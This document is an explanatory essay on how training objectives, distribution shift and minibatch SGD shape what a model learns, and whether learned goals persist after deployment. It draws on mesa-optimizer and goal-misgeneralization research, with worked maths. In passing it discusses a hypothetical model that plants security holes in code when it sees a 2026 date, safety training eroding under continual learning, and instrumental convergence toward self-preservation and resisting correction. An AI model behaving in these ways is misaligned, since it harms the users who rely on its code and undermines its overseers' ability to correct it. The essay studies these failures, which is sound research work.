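# How training objectives change under distribution shift and stochastic optimisation, and whether learned goals persist after deployment

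## Background: losses, data, batches and goals

To make software with machine learning, a developer chooses a measure of performance, and an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on that measure. The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that can have many billions of weights. Developers also choose the data and the algorithm, and they hope the finished model will behave sensibly on inputs they never tried.

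*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy case that illustrates most of the definitions. An agent learns to navigate mazes to reach a door, which happens to be red in every training maze. It is then tested in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It might go to the blue door, go to the red object, or wander aimlessly.

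### Loss and risk

Suppose the developer trains this agent on examples that each pair a picture of a maze, $x$, with the correct next move, $y$, which is the first step on the shortest route to the door. A *loss* $\ell$ maps the model's answer and the correct answer to a number that is low when they agree. The simplest loss is 0 for the right move and 1 for a wrong one. In practice developers prefer a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, such as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right move, because the training algorithm uses the slope of the loss to adjust the weights.

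Write $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. There are two ways to average its loss:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],\qquad \hat R(\theta)=\frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1),y_1)+\dots+\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)}{n}.$$

The *population risk* $R$ is the average loss over every maze that the distribution $P$ can produce, weighted by each maze's probability. The *empirical risk* $\hat R$ is the average loss over the $n$ mazes in the training set. Nobody can compute $R$, so training lowers $\hat R$ in the hope of lowering $R$ too. This can fail badly. For example, a lookup table of the correct answers for the $n$ training mazes has zero empirical risk but does no better than guessing on any other maze.

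Sources also differ on which population $P$ stands for. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats it as the source of the training data, while *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defines it as the range of situations that a model encounters after deployment. The two definitions agree only if the distribution doesn't shift between training and deployment.

### Minibatches and stochastic gradient descent

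To lower the empirical risk, the algorithm uses its gradient: the list of slopes that gives, for each weight, how fast the risk rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient, recomputes it and repeats. With millions of examples, each step would require a pass over all of them, so practitioners estimate the gradient from a *minibatch* $B$, a small random group of examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends 32 to 256 as a starting point. The update is

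$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeating it with a new minibatch each time is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD).

A uniformly random minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) explains that this is because the empirical risk is a plain average, so its gradient is an average too. For example, suppose a model has one weight, and the slopes of the loss on four mazes are 4, 2, 0 and −2, so the full gradient is 1. The six possible pairs of mazes have mean slopes of 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1. These also average to 1, though one of the six pairs pushes the weight the wrong way.

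That result covers one step from one setting of the weights, but training takes many steps, and each starts from the weights the previous one produced. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats SGD as a noisy, step-by-step version of *gradient flow*, the smooth path the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. With steps of finite size, the weights can drift off that path, and the drift can have a consistent direction. Runs also differ from one another because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A *random seed* is the number that fixes those choices.

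### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and a reward function scores the result, for example 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The developer supplies no worked answers. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. GRPO, a method now common for language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. The agent's own behaviour produces its training examples, so an agent that never turns left gets no information about what lies on the left.

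*Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from a model's existing weights, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. To make a chatbot, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements about which answers are better, often through a second model that predicts those judgements. Each stage has its own training objective, so a finished chatbot has no single training objective. Researchers have disputed what the objective amounts to outside the training data even for GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text.

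### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is later given. The joint distribution of inputs and correct answers factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers does not, as when the doors turn blue but the right move is still towards the door. In *concept shift*, the correct answers change for the same inputs, as when the mazes look the same but the agent's owner now wants it to fetch a key first. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspapers in different places that receive the same articles but differ in which ones count as local news.

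Covariate shift can be easy to miss. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but that accuracy would have meant very little for real patients.

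Concept shift can be impossible to detect from unlabelled data. If the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every correct label flips, no one could detect the change from unlabelled pictures, however many they collected. Any claim about how a model will behave under shift therefore rests on an assumption, stated or not, about how the old and new data relate.

### Three things that people call the objective

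The *training objective* is the loss or reward that developers write down, averaged over the training data. For the maze agent, it is "reach a door", scored on mazes with red doors. The *effective objective* is the function that the training updates reduce on average, given the data, step size and batches in use. It can differ from the training objective because finite, noisy steps cause drift. The *learned goal* is the aim that best explains the trained model's behaviour, inside and outside the training data. Unlike the two objectives, it is a property of the model rather than of the training process.

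The training objective, the effective objective and the learned goal can each change while another stays the same. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training mazes have a blue door and a red object somewhere else, the rest have a red door, and the loss is 1 whenever the agent ends up anywhere but the door. An agent that reliably goes to doors has risk 0 whatever $q$ is, while one that reliably goes to red things has risk $q$. The two agents do equally well on the training objective at $q=0$, but the door-seeking agent does better at $q=0.1$. Changing $q$ doesn't affect an agent that the developer has already deployed, which keeps its weights and learned goal until somebody retrains it. Changing the batch size instead changes the effective objective but not the training objective. If only the random seed changes, both objectives stay the same, yet at $q=0$ one run could produce an agent that goes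 to doors and another an agent that goes to red things.

Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model almost surely fails to minimise the population objective over all possible functions. They call the assumption that it does the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, which is the exact version of the common belief that a model ends up pursuing the objective it was trained on. They split the shortfall into approximation error (no setting of the network's weights computes the best function), estimation error (the empirical and population risks have different minima) and optimisation error (training stops short of the minimum), and argue that none of these is zero in practice.

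That conclusion seems right, although their claim that every part is non-negative is too strong, because stopping training early can produce a model that does better on the population than the exact minimiser of the empirical risk. The conclusion also has limited bearing on goals, because excess risk is an average. If a blue door turns up in one maze in a million, the red-seeker falls short of the optimum by one part in a million. A door-seeker that has the goal the developer intended, but gets lost in one maze in a hundred, falls short by ten thousand times as much.

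### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

The modern form of the worry about learned goals, and much of its vocabulary, comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They call the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and the training objective the *base objective*. A trained network might also work by search, generating possible plans and picking those that score well on some criterion represented inside it. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below", and its internal criterion the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion produced good performance in training, and no programmer writes it.

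Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is over, the model's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. The weights of the agent in the maze determine what it does, so if they encode a search for red things, it will search for them competently even in a maze where the door is blue. They call a model *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not across the situations it may meet later, and *robustly aligned* if the agreement holds there too. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers wanted.

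Many networks may have no mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and an image classifier may be more like a bottle cap than a planner. Behaviour alone does not show whether a network searches, because that is a fact about its internal mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, the objective that perfect inference from a system's behaviour would recover. A "learned goal" is an objective of this kind. The term applies without any knowledge of the mechanism, but it can be uninformative: the behavioural objective of a bottle cap is to behave like a bottle cap. Attributing a goal to a model is informative only if the goal predicts behaviour on inputs that were not used to infer it. "Goes to red things" passes that test if the agent walks past a blue door to reach a red object, much as a trained coin-collecting agent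 ran past the coin after experimenters moved it.

### Four cases of persistence

Whether a learned goal persists depends on what happens to the system after deployment. There are four cases, and a single product can be in several at once.

The simplest case is *fixed weights with new inputs*. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat detector that a company builds into a cat door, installs in a customer's home and never updates. The model remains the same function, so its goal cannot change, but that goal and the intended one may call for different behaviour on a new input. Persistence here is a question about generalisation, namely whether the aim that explained the model's behaviour in testing still explains it at the blue door.

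With *fixed weights and a growing context*, the function stays the same but its input grows. Each time a language model responds, it takes in the whole session so far, including its own earlier answers. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write the output as a draw from $p(\cdot\mid z,x)$, where $x$ is the current query and $z$ is a state built up over past turns. The same query can therefore get a different answer on turn 200 than on turn 1. The state resets when the session ends. The paper cites evidence that current language models lose abilities, and sometimes their safeguards, over long contexts.

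In *periodic retraining*, the developer gathers new data, updates the weights by optimising the training objective again, and releases a new version. For slow shifts, the textbook advice is to start from the old weights and take a few more steps on recent data. Testing whether a goal persists then means comparing versions, and developers can at least test each version before releasing it. However, the usual alignment methods do not fit this cycle well. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, observes that traditional RLHF pipelines are designed for a single pass over a fixed set of preferences, so incorporating a later correction requires running the whole pipeline again.

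In *continual learning* the system makes lasting updates to itself during use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, puts this in one equation:

$$(\theta_{n+1},s_{n+1})=U_n(\theta_n,s_n,e_n).$$

New experience $e_n$ changes the weights $\theta_n$, a store $s_n$ of notes, skills and records outside the weights, or both. An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that write natural-language skills for themselves while the model stays frozen, and warns that a rule learned on one kind of bug can later enter the prompts for different ones. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a 9-billion-parameter model through 109 tasks in four environments. Replaying its earlier attempts in its context raised average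 success from 28.8% to 49.4% without changing the weights, and adding GRPO updates to the weights raised it to 51.6%. With replay alone, the agent often skipped inspecting and verifying its current task, and the weight updates partly restored those habits. These differences in success rates and habits do not show that the agent's goals changed.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that a model that can forget old skills could also forget its safety training, because continual learning overwrites the weights that store both. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* likens deployment to another phase of training with a new objective, which is to do well at whatever job the user assigns. Both pieces reason from how the systems work and report no measurements of a goal changing.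 The forum post also stresses the importance of limiting the weight updates, since without a limit a system can move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested.

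## What a loss leaves open outside its training data

### Four readings of GPT-3's objective

To judge whether a deployed model still has the goal that its developers trained it for, one has to know what that goal amounts to on inputs that never came up in training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting and safety, ran into this difficulty with GPT-3 and posted it as a forum question, *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?*. He was trying to picture an inner alignment failure for GPT-3. That would have to be a deployment in which the model did much worse, by the standard of the base objective, than it had done in training. But scoring the model on a new prompt requires a base objective that covers new prompts, and Kokotajlo could think of four candidates:

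- *Any text*: predict the next word.
- *2019 internet*: predict the next word, supposing that the passage is typical internet text from 2019.
- *Dataset*: predict the next word, supposing that the passage is a random draw from GPT-3's dataset, with the weights that OpenAI gave to each part.
- *Seen text*: the same, but with the dataset cut down to the passages that GPT-3 actually saw, weighted by how often it saw them.

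The dataset and seen-text readings differ considerably for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports that a filtered scrape of the web called Common Crawl held 410 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and made up 60% of the training mix. English Wikipedia held 3 billion tokens and made up 3%. During training, GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through only 44% of Common Crawl. On average, a Wikipedia passage therefore counted nearly eight times as much as a Common Crawl passage, and more than half of Common Crawl was in the dataset but not in the seen text.

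Kokotajlo thought these two narrower readings fit best with what OpenAI did, but both are undefined on any prompt that wasn't in the dataset. No behaviour on such a prompt can then count as bad, so no model can be pseudo-aligned, and inner alignment failure becomes impossible by definition. The two broader readings avoid this problem, but they can conflict with each other. Given a prompt dated 2026, the right continuation on the any-text reading is the text that would come next in a real 2026 document, while on the 2019-internet reading it is what somebody in 2019 would write under a made-up date. GPT-3 would have gone through the same weight updates on all four readings, so we can't tell from the training run which one is right.

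Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that this was the wrong question. He preferred to ask for GPT-3's *training story*, meaning what sort of model the developers wanted and why they expected training to produce it rather than something else. He noted that most optimism about language models rests on the hope that they generalise in some better way than by pursuing predictive accuracy, so we learn little from showing that a model doesn't pursue it. Kokotajlo liked the proposal but worried that a standard based on intentions is easy to interpret loosely, and that people would use it to persuade themselves that their system does what they intended.

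Another commenter accepted the dataset reading and its consequence that there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received for text outside its training data. There is only a counterfactual about the signal it would have received if OpenAI had trained on that text. This seems to describe the training run correctly. But the signal depends on which words come next in the imagined document, so the counterfactual has no definite answer until somebody supplies the document.

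Kokotajlo suggested admitting that the base objective is ambiguous and arguing for inner alignment problems using only models that are misaligned under every reasonable reading of it. A model that continues a 2026 prompt in the manner of 2019 would then be a borderline case. One that put security holes into code whenever it saw a 2026 date would be misaligned under every reading that covers the prompt. He also used the ambiguity to argue that anyone who expects a model to learn "the" objective has to say which one, and that the model could then plausibly learn one of the others. Requiring misalignment under every reasonable reading leaves a lot of behaviour unclassified, but the classifications it does give don't depend on how the objective is worded.

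### A worked example with two data points

The four readings use the same loss but average it over different distributions. How much the distribution matters depends on what the model can represent.

Suppose the correct answer is always $y=x^2$ and the training inputs are $x=1$ and $x=2$, with correct answers 1 and 4. A developer fits a straight line through the origin, $f(x)=wx$, using squared error. If a fraction $p$ of the data has $x=1$, the risk and its minimum are

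$$R_p(w)=p\,(w-1)^2+(1-p)\,(2w-4)^2,\qquad w^*=\frac{8-7p}{4-3p}.$$

The best $w$ is 1.31 when the weight on $x=1$ is 0.9, and 1.97 when it is 0.1. Covariate shift alone causes this change. A developer who trains at $p=0.9$ and deploys at $p=0.1$ gets a loss of 1.73, about 18 times the 0.097 that the best line for the new mix would achieve.

Adding a feature gives $f(x)=ax+bx^2$. Fitting both points exactly requires $a+b=1$ and $2a+4b=4$, and the only solution is $a=0$, $b=1$. The loss at each point is then zero, so the points' weights no longer affect the solution as long as both are positive.

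With a cubic feature as well, there are three unknowns and still only two equations. Every function of the form

$$f_c(x)=x^2+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

has zero loss, because the extra term vanishes at both training inputs. At $x=3$ it predicts $9+6c$, which is 15 for $c=1$ and 0 for $c=-1.5$. The same thing happens between the training points: at $x=1.5$ the prediction is $2.25-0.375c$.

| Features | Best fit, weight 0.9 on $x=1$ | Best fit, weight 0.1 on $x=1$ | Prediction at $x=3$ (truth: 9) |
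|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $1.31x$ | $1.97x$ | 3.9 or 5.9 |
| $x,\ x^2$ | $x^2$ | $x^2$ | 9 |
| $x,\ x^2,\ x^3$ | $x^2+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$, any $c$ | the same, any $c$ | $9+6c$ |

If a model is too limited to fit the truth, its target changes with the data, but if it is rich enough, the target stays the same on the *support*, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. Off the support, the data alone don't constrain the model, so any constraint comes from what the model can represent. The two-feature model gets $x=3$ right only because the developer happened to give it exactly the features needed to fit the truth.

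### When the mix of data matters

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) recounts Shimodaira's result from 2000 that when, for example, a straight line is fitted to a quadratic function, the ordinary fit can be far from the best one for the test inputs. The paper extends this to kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that runs from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the sample grows, the fit converges to the function in the model class that is closest to the true function, called the *projection*. The data weights determine what counts as closest, so changing them changes the projection, unless the class contains the true function.

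The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. For the straight line, a developer who has data at $p=0.9$ and expects $p=0.1$ would multiply errors at $x=1$ by one ninth and errors at $x=2$ by nine, which brings $w$ back to 1.97. The method fails at $x=3$ because the training probability there is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

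If the model class does contain the truth, no correction is needed. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that in this case no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. Up to a logarithmic factor, the excess loss in deployment shrinks as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

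where $n$ is the number of training examples and the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how sensitive the loss is to each parameter on training and deployment inputs. Suppose the answers in the two-feature example contain some noise and the developer deploys the model only at $x=3$. The trace is then $9/p+9/(1-p)$, which is 36 for an even mix and 100 at $p=0.9$, against 2 with no shift at all. The mix doesn't move the target, but a lopsided one nearly triples the number of examples needed to reach it.

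Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are so expressive that this favourable case is approximately the normal one. Their inference is incomplete, because a network expressive enough to contain the true function can also contain many others that match it on the training inputs. With the cubic feature, $\mathcal{I}_S$ has no inverse and the loss lacks the unique minimum that their main theorem assumes. Gogolashvili and colleagues add that even very flexible models can be misspecified, for instance when the true function has jumps and the model class is smooth.

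For neural networks that classify, importance weights often do very little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that on linearly separable data the weights moved the decision boundary early in training, but the effect faded as every version converged to the boundary with the widest margin. Networks trained on small photographs behaved similarly. The obvious suspect is the size of the networks, but *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the effect to the shape of the loss. The usual classification loss falls off like $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model gets an example right. Multiplying it by 9 gives

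$$9e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln 9)}\approx e^{-(m-2.2)},$$

which is the same as shifting the margin by 2.2. As training continues and margins grow, a fixed shift stops mattering. If the loss falls off like $1/m$ instead, a factor of 9 rescales the margin by the same proportion however large it gets, so the weights keep their influence. The data weights can therefore affect which of several perfect classifiers training selects, even though they have no effect on which classifiers are perfect.

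### When the correct answers change

When the correct answers change, so does the best fit for every model, even a flexible one. Suppose the answer at $x=2$ becomes 5. The two-feature fit is then $-0.5x+1.5x^2$, which predicts 12 at $x=3$. Reweighting the old data could not have produced this function.

If the data contain both old and new answers, with a fraction $r$ of new ones at $x=2$, the best prediction there is $4+r$, so the mix matters again however flexible the model is. This applies to GPT-3's dataset, since the same opening words can continue differently on Wikipedia and elsewhere on the web. Suppose an opening is equally common in Wikipedia and Common Crawl, but a date follows it 90% of the time in Wikipedia and 10% of the time in Common Crawl. Considering only those two sources, the best prediction gives a date a probability of 14% under OpenAI's weights and 50% under equal weights.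 Reweighting the sources changes $p(y\mid x)$ whenever the opening words don't reveal the source, so it isn't covariate shift, though it resembles it. Separately, a deployed model can alter the inputs and answers in its own later training data.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Its simplest illustration is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which is the situation with the cubic feature.

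*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes underspecification from a *structural* failure, in which doing well on the training distribution conflicts with doing well in deployment. In one medical study, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the best predictor on the training distribution had to use them, and every well-trained copy should share that flaw. The straight line is also a structural failure, since every full training run at $p=0.9$ ends at 1.31. Under underspecification, identically trained models disagree with each other in deployment.

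Ordinary validation doesn't help in choosing $c$, because a held-out test set from the same source contains only more points at $x=1$ and $x=2$, where every $f_c$ is perfect. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, performance inside and outside the training distribution need not go together. It also warns that good performance on one shifted test set can be an accident, and the same model may fail on the next.

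In practice, the starting coefficients and the training algorithm determine $c$. If the developer starts all three coefficients at zero and runs plain gradient descent, the weights converge to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. That gives $c=3/14$ and a prediction of about 10.3 at $x=3$. Other starting points give other values of $c$, because the gradient is always zero in the direction that changes $c$ alone. A preference like this, which comes from the model and the training algorithm rather than the data, is called an *inductive bias*. The implicit regulariser that finite steps and minibatches add to the loss also creates such preferences.

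### The same gap in language models

Kokotajlo's undefined prompts have an exact counterpart in the theory of language models. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) consider a model trained on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero under the training distribution, which therefore defines no correct completion. One can still ask whether the model will complete it so that the counts match.

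The loss leaves this open. The usual measure of a language model's shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which its average log loss exceeds the lowest possible. Each prompt $z$ of a given length adds

$$p(z)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

to the total, where $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the model's. If $p(z)=0$, nothing the model does after $z$ affects its score, even with unlimited training and test data. The model that Reizinger and colleagues trained did even up the counts on 43.7% of such prompts, which they put down to inductive bias.

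Reizinger and colleagues argue that even if no string on the real internet has a probability of exactly zero, a very low probability has nearly the same effect. If a prompt makes up a billionth of the data, and a model gives its one correct completion a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, the model will almost certainly get that prompt wrong. This adds only $2\times10^{-8}$ to its average loss, which is too small a difference to measure in practice.

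They also apply this to *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. For a simplified model of text, they prove that a predictor can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still lack this ability. In-context learning is the focus of Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper and the feature that made the model famous. Since it came from something other than low loss alone, the gap between loss and behaviour can produce useful abilities as well as bad surprises.

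### Is the objective or the model at fault?

When a model with $c=1$ predicts 15 at $x=3$, one can blame the training objective or the model. The forum post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* blames the objective. It defines outer alignment as the condition that every system that does well in training also does well in deployment. On that definition, if a model is optimal in training and bad in deployment, the objective was wrong, and inner alignment can fail only when optimisation is imperfect. The post's main example is evolution. Our distant ancestors had no access to birth control, so wanting it did not reduce their number of offspring. Natural selection therefore did not act against the trait, just as the data at $x=1$ and $x=2$ did not constrain $c$.

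One commenter objected that training and deployment always differ somewhat, so this definition would make almost every failure an outer one. Hubinger said that outer alignment, as he defines it, depends only on the reward function, evaluated over all possible data and not just the training data. Squared error would penalise a prediction of 15 wherever $x=3$ came up, so on his view the objective is fine and the model is at fault. An update to the post accepts this as a reasonable division and restates the claim to say that outer alignment, no generalisation error and full optimisation together imply alignment.

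Both sides agree about what happens to $c$ but disagree about whether the word "objective" covers the data. If it does, as with the training objective, developers can repair the objective by adding examples at $x=3$. If it doesn't, adding those examples would be repairing the model instead. The appeal to unlimited data also needs care, because unlimited data from $x=1$ and $x=2$ would still leave $c$ free.

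*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes to narrow the gap by testing models against requirements they were not trained on. It defines an objective called *Aligned-PAC*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how well a learner will do on new examples. In its basic form, the objective is the probability that a model violates a requirement drawn at random from some distribution. Each requirement has its own threshold, so exceeding one cannot make up for failing another. Developers hold back some requirements for validation, as they do with data.

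In the worked example, a held-back requirement might be that the function never decreases for positive $x$. This rules out every negative $c$ and every $c$ above about 1.82, so the prediction at $x=3$ must lie between 9 and 19.9, which is an improvement but still a wide range. The source of requirements also has limited support. If it never produces a requirement that bears on some kind of behaviour, a model can pass every test and still behave badly in that respect.

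### Which errors change the objective?

The *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* of Maier and colleagues, that training returns a minimiser of the population objective, fails clearly in this example. Write $f^*$ for the best possible function, $\theta^*$ for the weights with the lowest population risk, $\tilde\theta$ for the weights with the lowest empirical risk, and $\hat\theta$ for the weights that training returns. The split that Maier and colleagues use is

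$$R(f_{\hat\theta})-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_{\hat\theta})-R(f_{\tilde\theta})}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\tilde\theta})-R(f_{\theta^*})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\theta^*})-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Suppose the developer trains the straight line at $p=0.9$, stops early at $w=1.2$ and deploys it on an even mix. Its risk in deployment is 1.30. The best line for the even mix has $w=1.8$ and a risk of 0.40, all of it approximation error. Training on the wrong mix adds an estimation error of 0.61, and stopping early adds an optimisation error of 0.29.

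Maier and colleagues say that approximation and optimisation errors leave the learning objective unchanged, whereas estimation error alters it, because the empirical risk is a different function from the population risk. This is correct about the formula, since the developer has written down the same $\hat R$ whatever network or algorithm minimises it, but it is much less useful as a guide to what a model learns.

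When estimation error is defined relative to the deployment population, it combines the problem of chance variation in a small sample with that of any shift between training and deployment. More data from the same source reduces only the chance variation.

The split between estimation and optimisation error also stops being unique when several models tie on the training data. Suppose a third of deployment cases have $x=3$ and training returns $c=1$, for an excess risk of 12. The whole 12 is optimisation error if $\tilde\theta$ is the solution with $c=0$, but estimation error if it is the solution with $c=1$. Both solutions minimise the empirical risk exactly, so the definitions give no reason to choose one over the other. When underspecification is severe, the question of which error caused the excess risk may have no answer.

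More importantly, the other two errors can change what a model learns even though the formula stays the same. The data mix affects the straight line only because of approximation error. For optimisation error, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem, which can be illustrated by a mouse in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of training mazes in which the two goals require different behaviour, $\beta$ the same fraction in deployment, and $C$ a threshold such that pursuing the proxy in one of those mazes can lose more than $C$ in reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training returns some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. Then, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one such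 policy pursues the corner perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible reward by more than $\beta C$.

The training data in this theorem can include mazes that tell the two goals apart, and the reward there favours the cheese. With $\alpha$ at 0.1% and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the mistake lowers the average reward too little for imperfect training to be sure of removing it. The theorem proves that a policy that makes this mistake exists, which is enough to show that optimisation error isn't harmless. It doesn't estimate how often training would find such a policy, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave inductive bias out of the analysis. They also prove that a different objective would solve the problem in principle. If an adversary keeps choosing the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of its best possible score, then a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the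 best worst-case result is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on any mix of the available mazes. This requires that developers can generate the mazes that distinguish the two goals and can trust the reward there.

### Does a limit on optimisation follow?

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how hard they optimise. They argue from *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Let $\xi$ be the difference between the proxy that training maximises and the true goal. In the mathematical results they cite, further optimisation stays useful if extreme values of $\xi$ are rarer than extreme values of the goal. If they are more common, further optimisation can make matters worse, possibly without bound. Nobody can measure in advance how common these extremes are, and Maier and colleagues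 regard the harmful case as a plausible default. They then add *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that a wide range of final goals would lead a capable system to preserve itself, gain resources and resist correction.

The failure of the Objective Satisfaction Assumption isn't enough to establish this conclusion, because it shows that a gap exists but implies nothing about the gap's size or tails. In the worked example, the loss is flat along the direction of $c$, so further training makes the prediction at $x=3$ neither better nor worse. For the straight line, the effect depends on where training starts. If a developer trains at $p=0.9$ and deploys at $p=0.1$, training to the minimum raises the deployment loss from 0.1 to 1.73 when $w$ starts at 2, but lowers it from 14.5 to 1.73 when $w$ starts at 0.

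The particular limits they suggest also have drawbacks by their own analysis. Stopping training early makes $\varepsilon$ larger, and by the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a larger $\varepsilon$ allows more policies that pursue the wrong goal. Restricting what the model can represent increases approximation error and makes the target depend more on the mix of data. A better argument for a limit would be that a weaker system with the wrong goal does less damage than a stronger one. That argument depends on what capable systems do with their goals, so it needs the premise about instrumental convergence, for which the three-way split of the error provides no evidence.

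## What minibatch updates minimise on average

The best fits in the examples so far came from setting the slope of the average loss to zero. SGD instead follows the slope of the loss on one minibatch at a time. Over an *epoch*, a full pass through the training data, the steps affect one another in ways that add up to a small drift in a consistent direction. This drift is the slope of an extra term that isn't in the training loss. The training loss plus that term is the *modified loss*, the closest thing to a formula for the effective objective.

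### Two batches that disagree

Suppose a model has a single weight $\omega$ and its training set splits into a gentle batch and a steep batch, with losses

$$\hat C_0(\omega)=\tfrac12(\omega-1)^2,\qquad \hat C_1(\omega)=\tfrac32(\omega+1)^2.$$

The gentle batch's loss is lowest at 1 and the steep batch's at −1. The average loss is lowest at a weighted average of these two points. The steep batch's loss curves three times as sharply, so its point gets three quarters of the weight, which puts the minimum at $0.25(1)+0.75(-1)=-0.5$.

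With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the gentle batch takes $\omega$ to $0.9\omega+0.1$, and a step on the steep batch takes it to $0.7\omega-0.3$. An epoch takes $\omega$ to $0.63\omega-0.23$ if the gentle batch comes first, and to $0.63\omega-0.17$ if the steep batch does. If each epoch picks its order at random, the mean of $\omega$ at the end of an epoch converges to the solution of $\omega=0.63\omega-0.20$, which is about −0.541.

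The mean is closer to the steep batch's minimum because each step partly undoes the one before it. The second step removes 30% of the first step's contribution if the steep batch comes second, and 10% if the gentle batch does. Averaged over the two orders, the gentle batch loses 15% of its contribution and the steep batch loses 5%, so the steep batch's share rises from 75% to 77%.

| Procedure, at a learning rate of 0.1 | Where $\omega$ settles |
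|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | −0.5 |
| Minimum of the modified loss | −0.533 |
| SGD, random order each epoch (mean at end of epoch) | −0.541 |
| SGD, gentle batch always first | −0.622 |
| SGD, steep batch always first | −0.459 |
| SGD, independent random draw at every step (mean) | −0.5 |

### Deriving the modified loss

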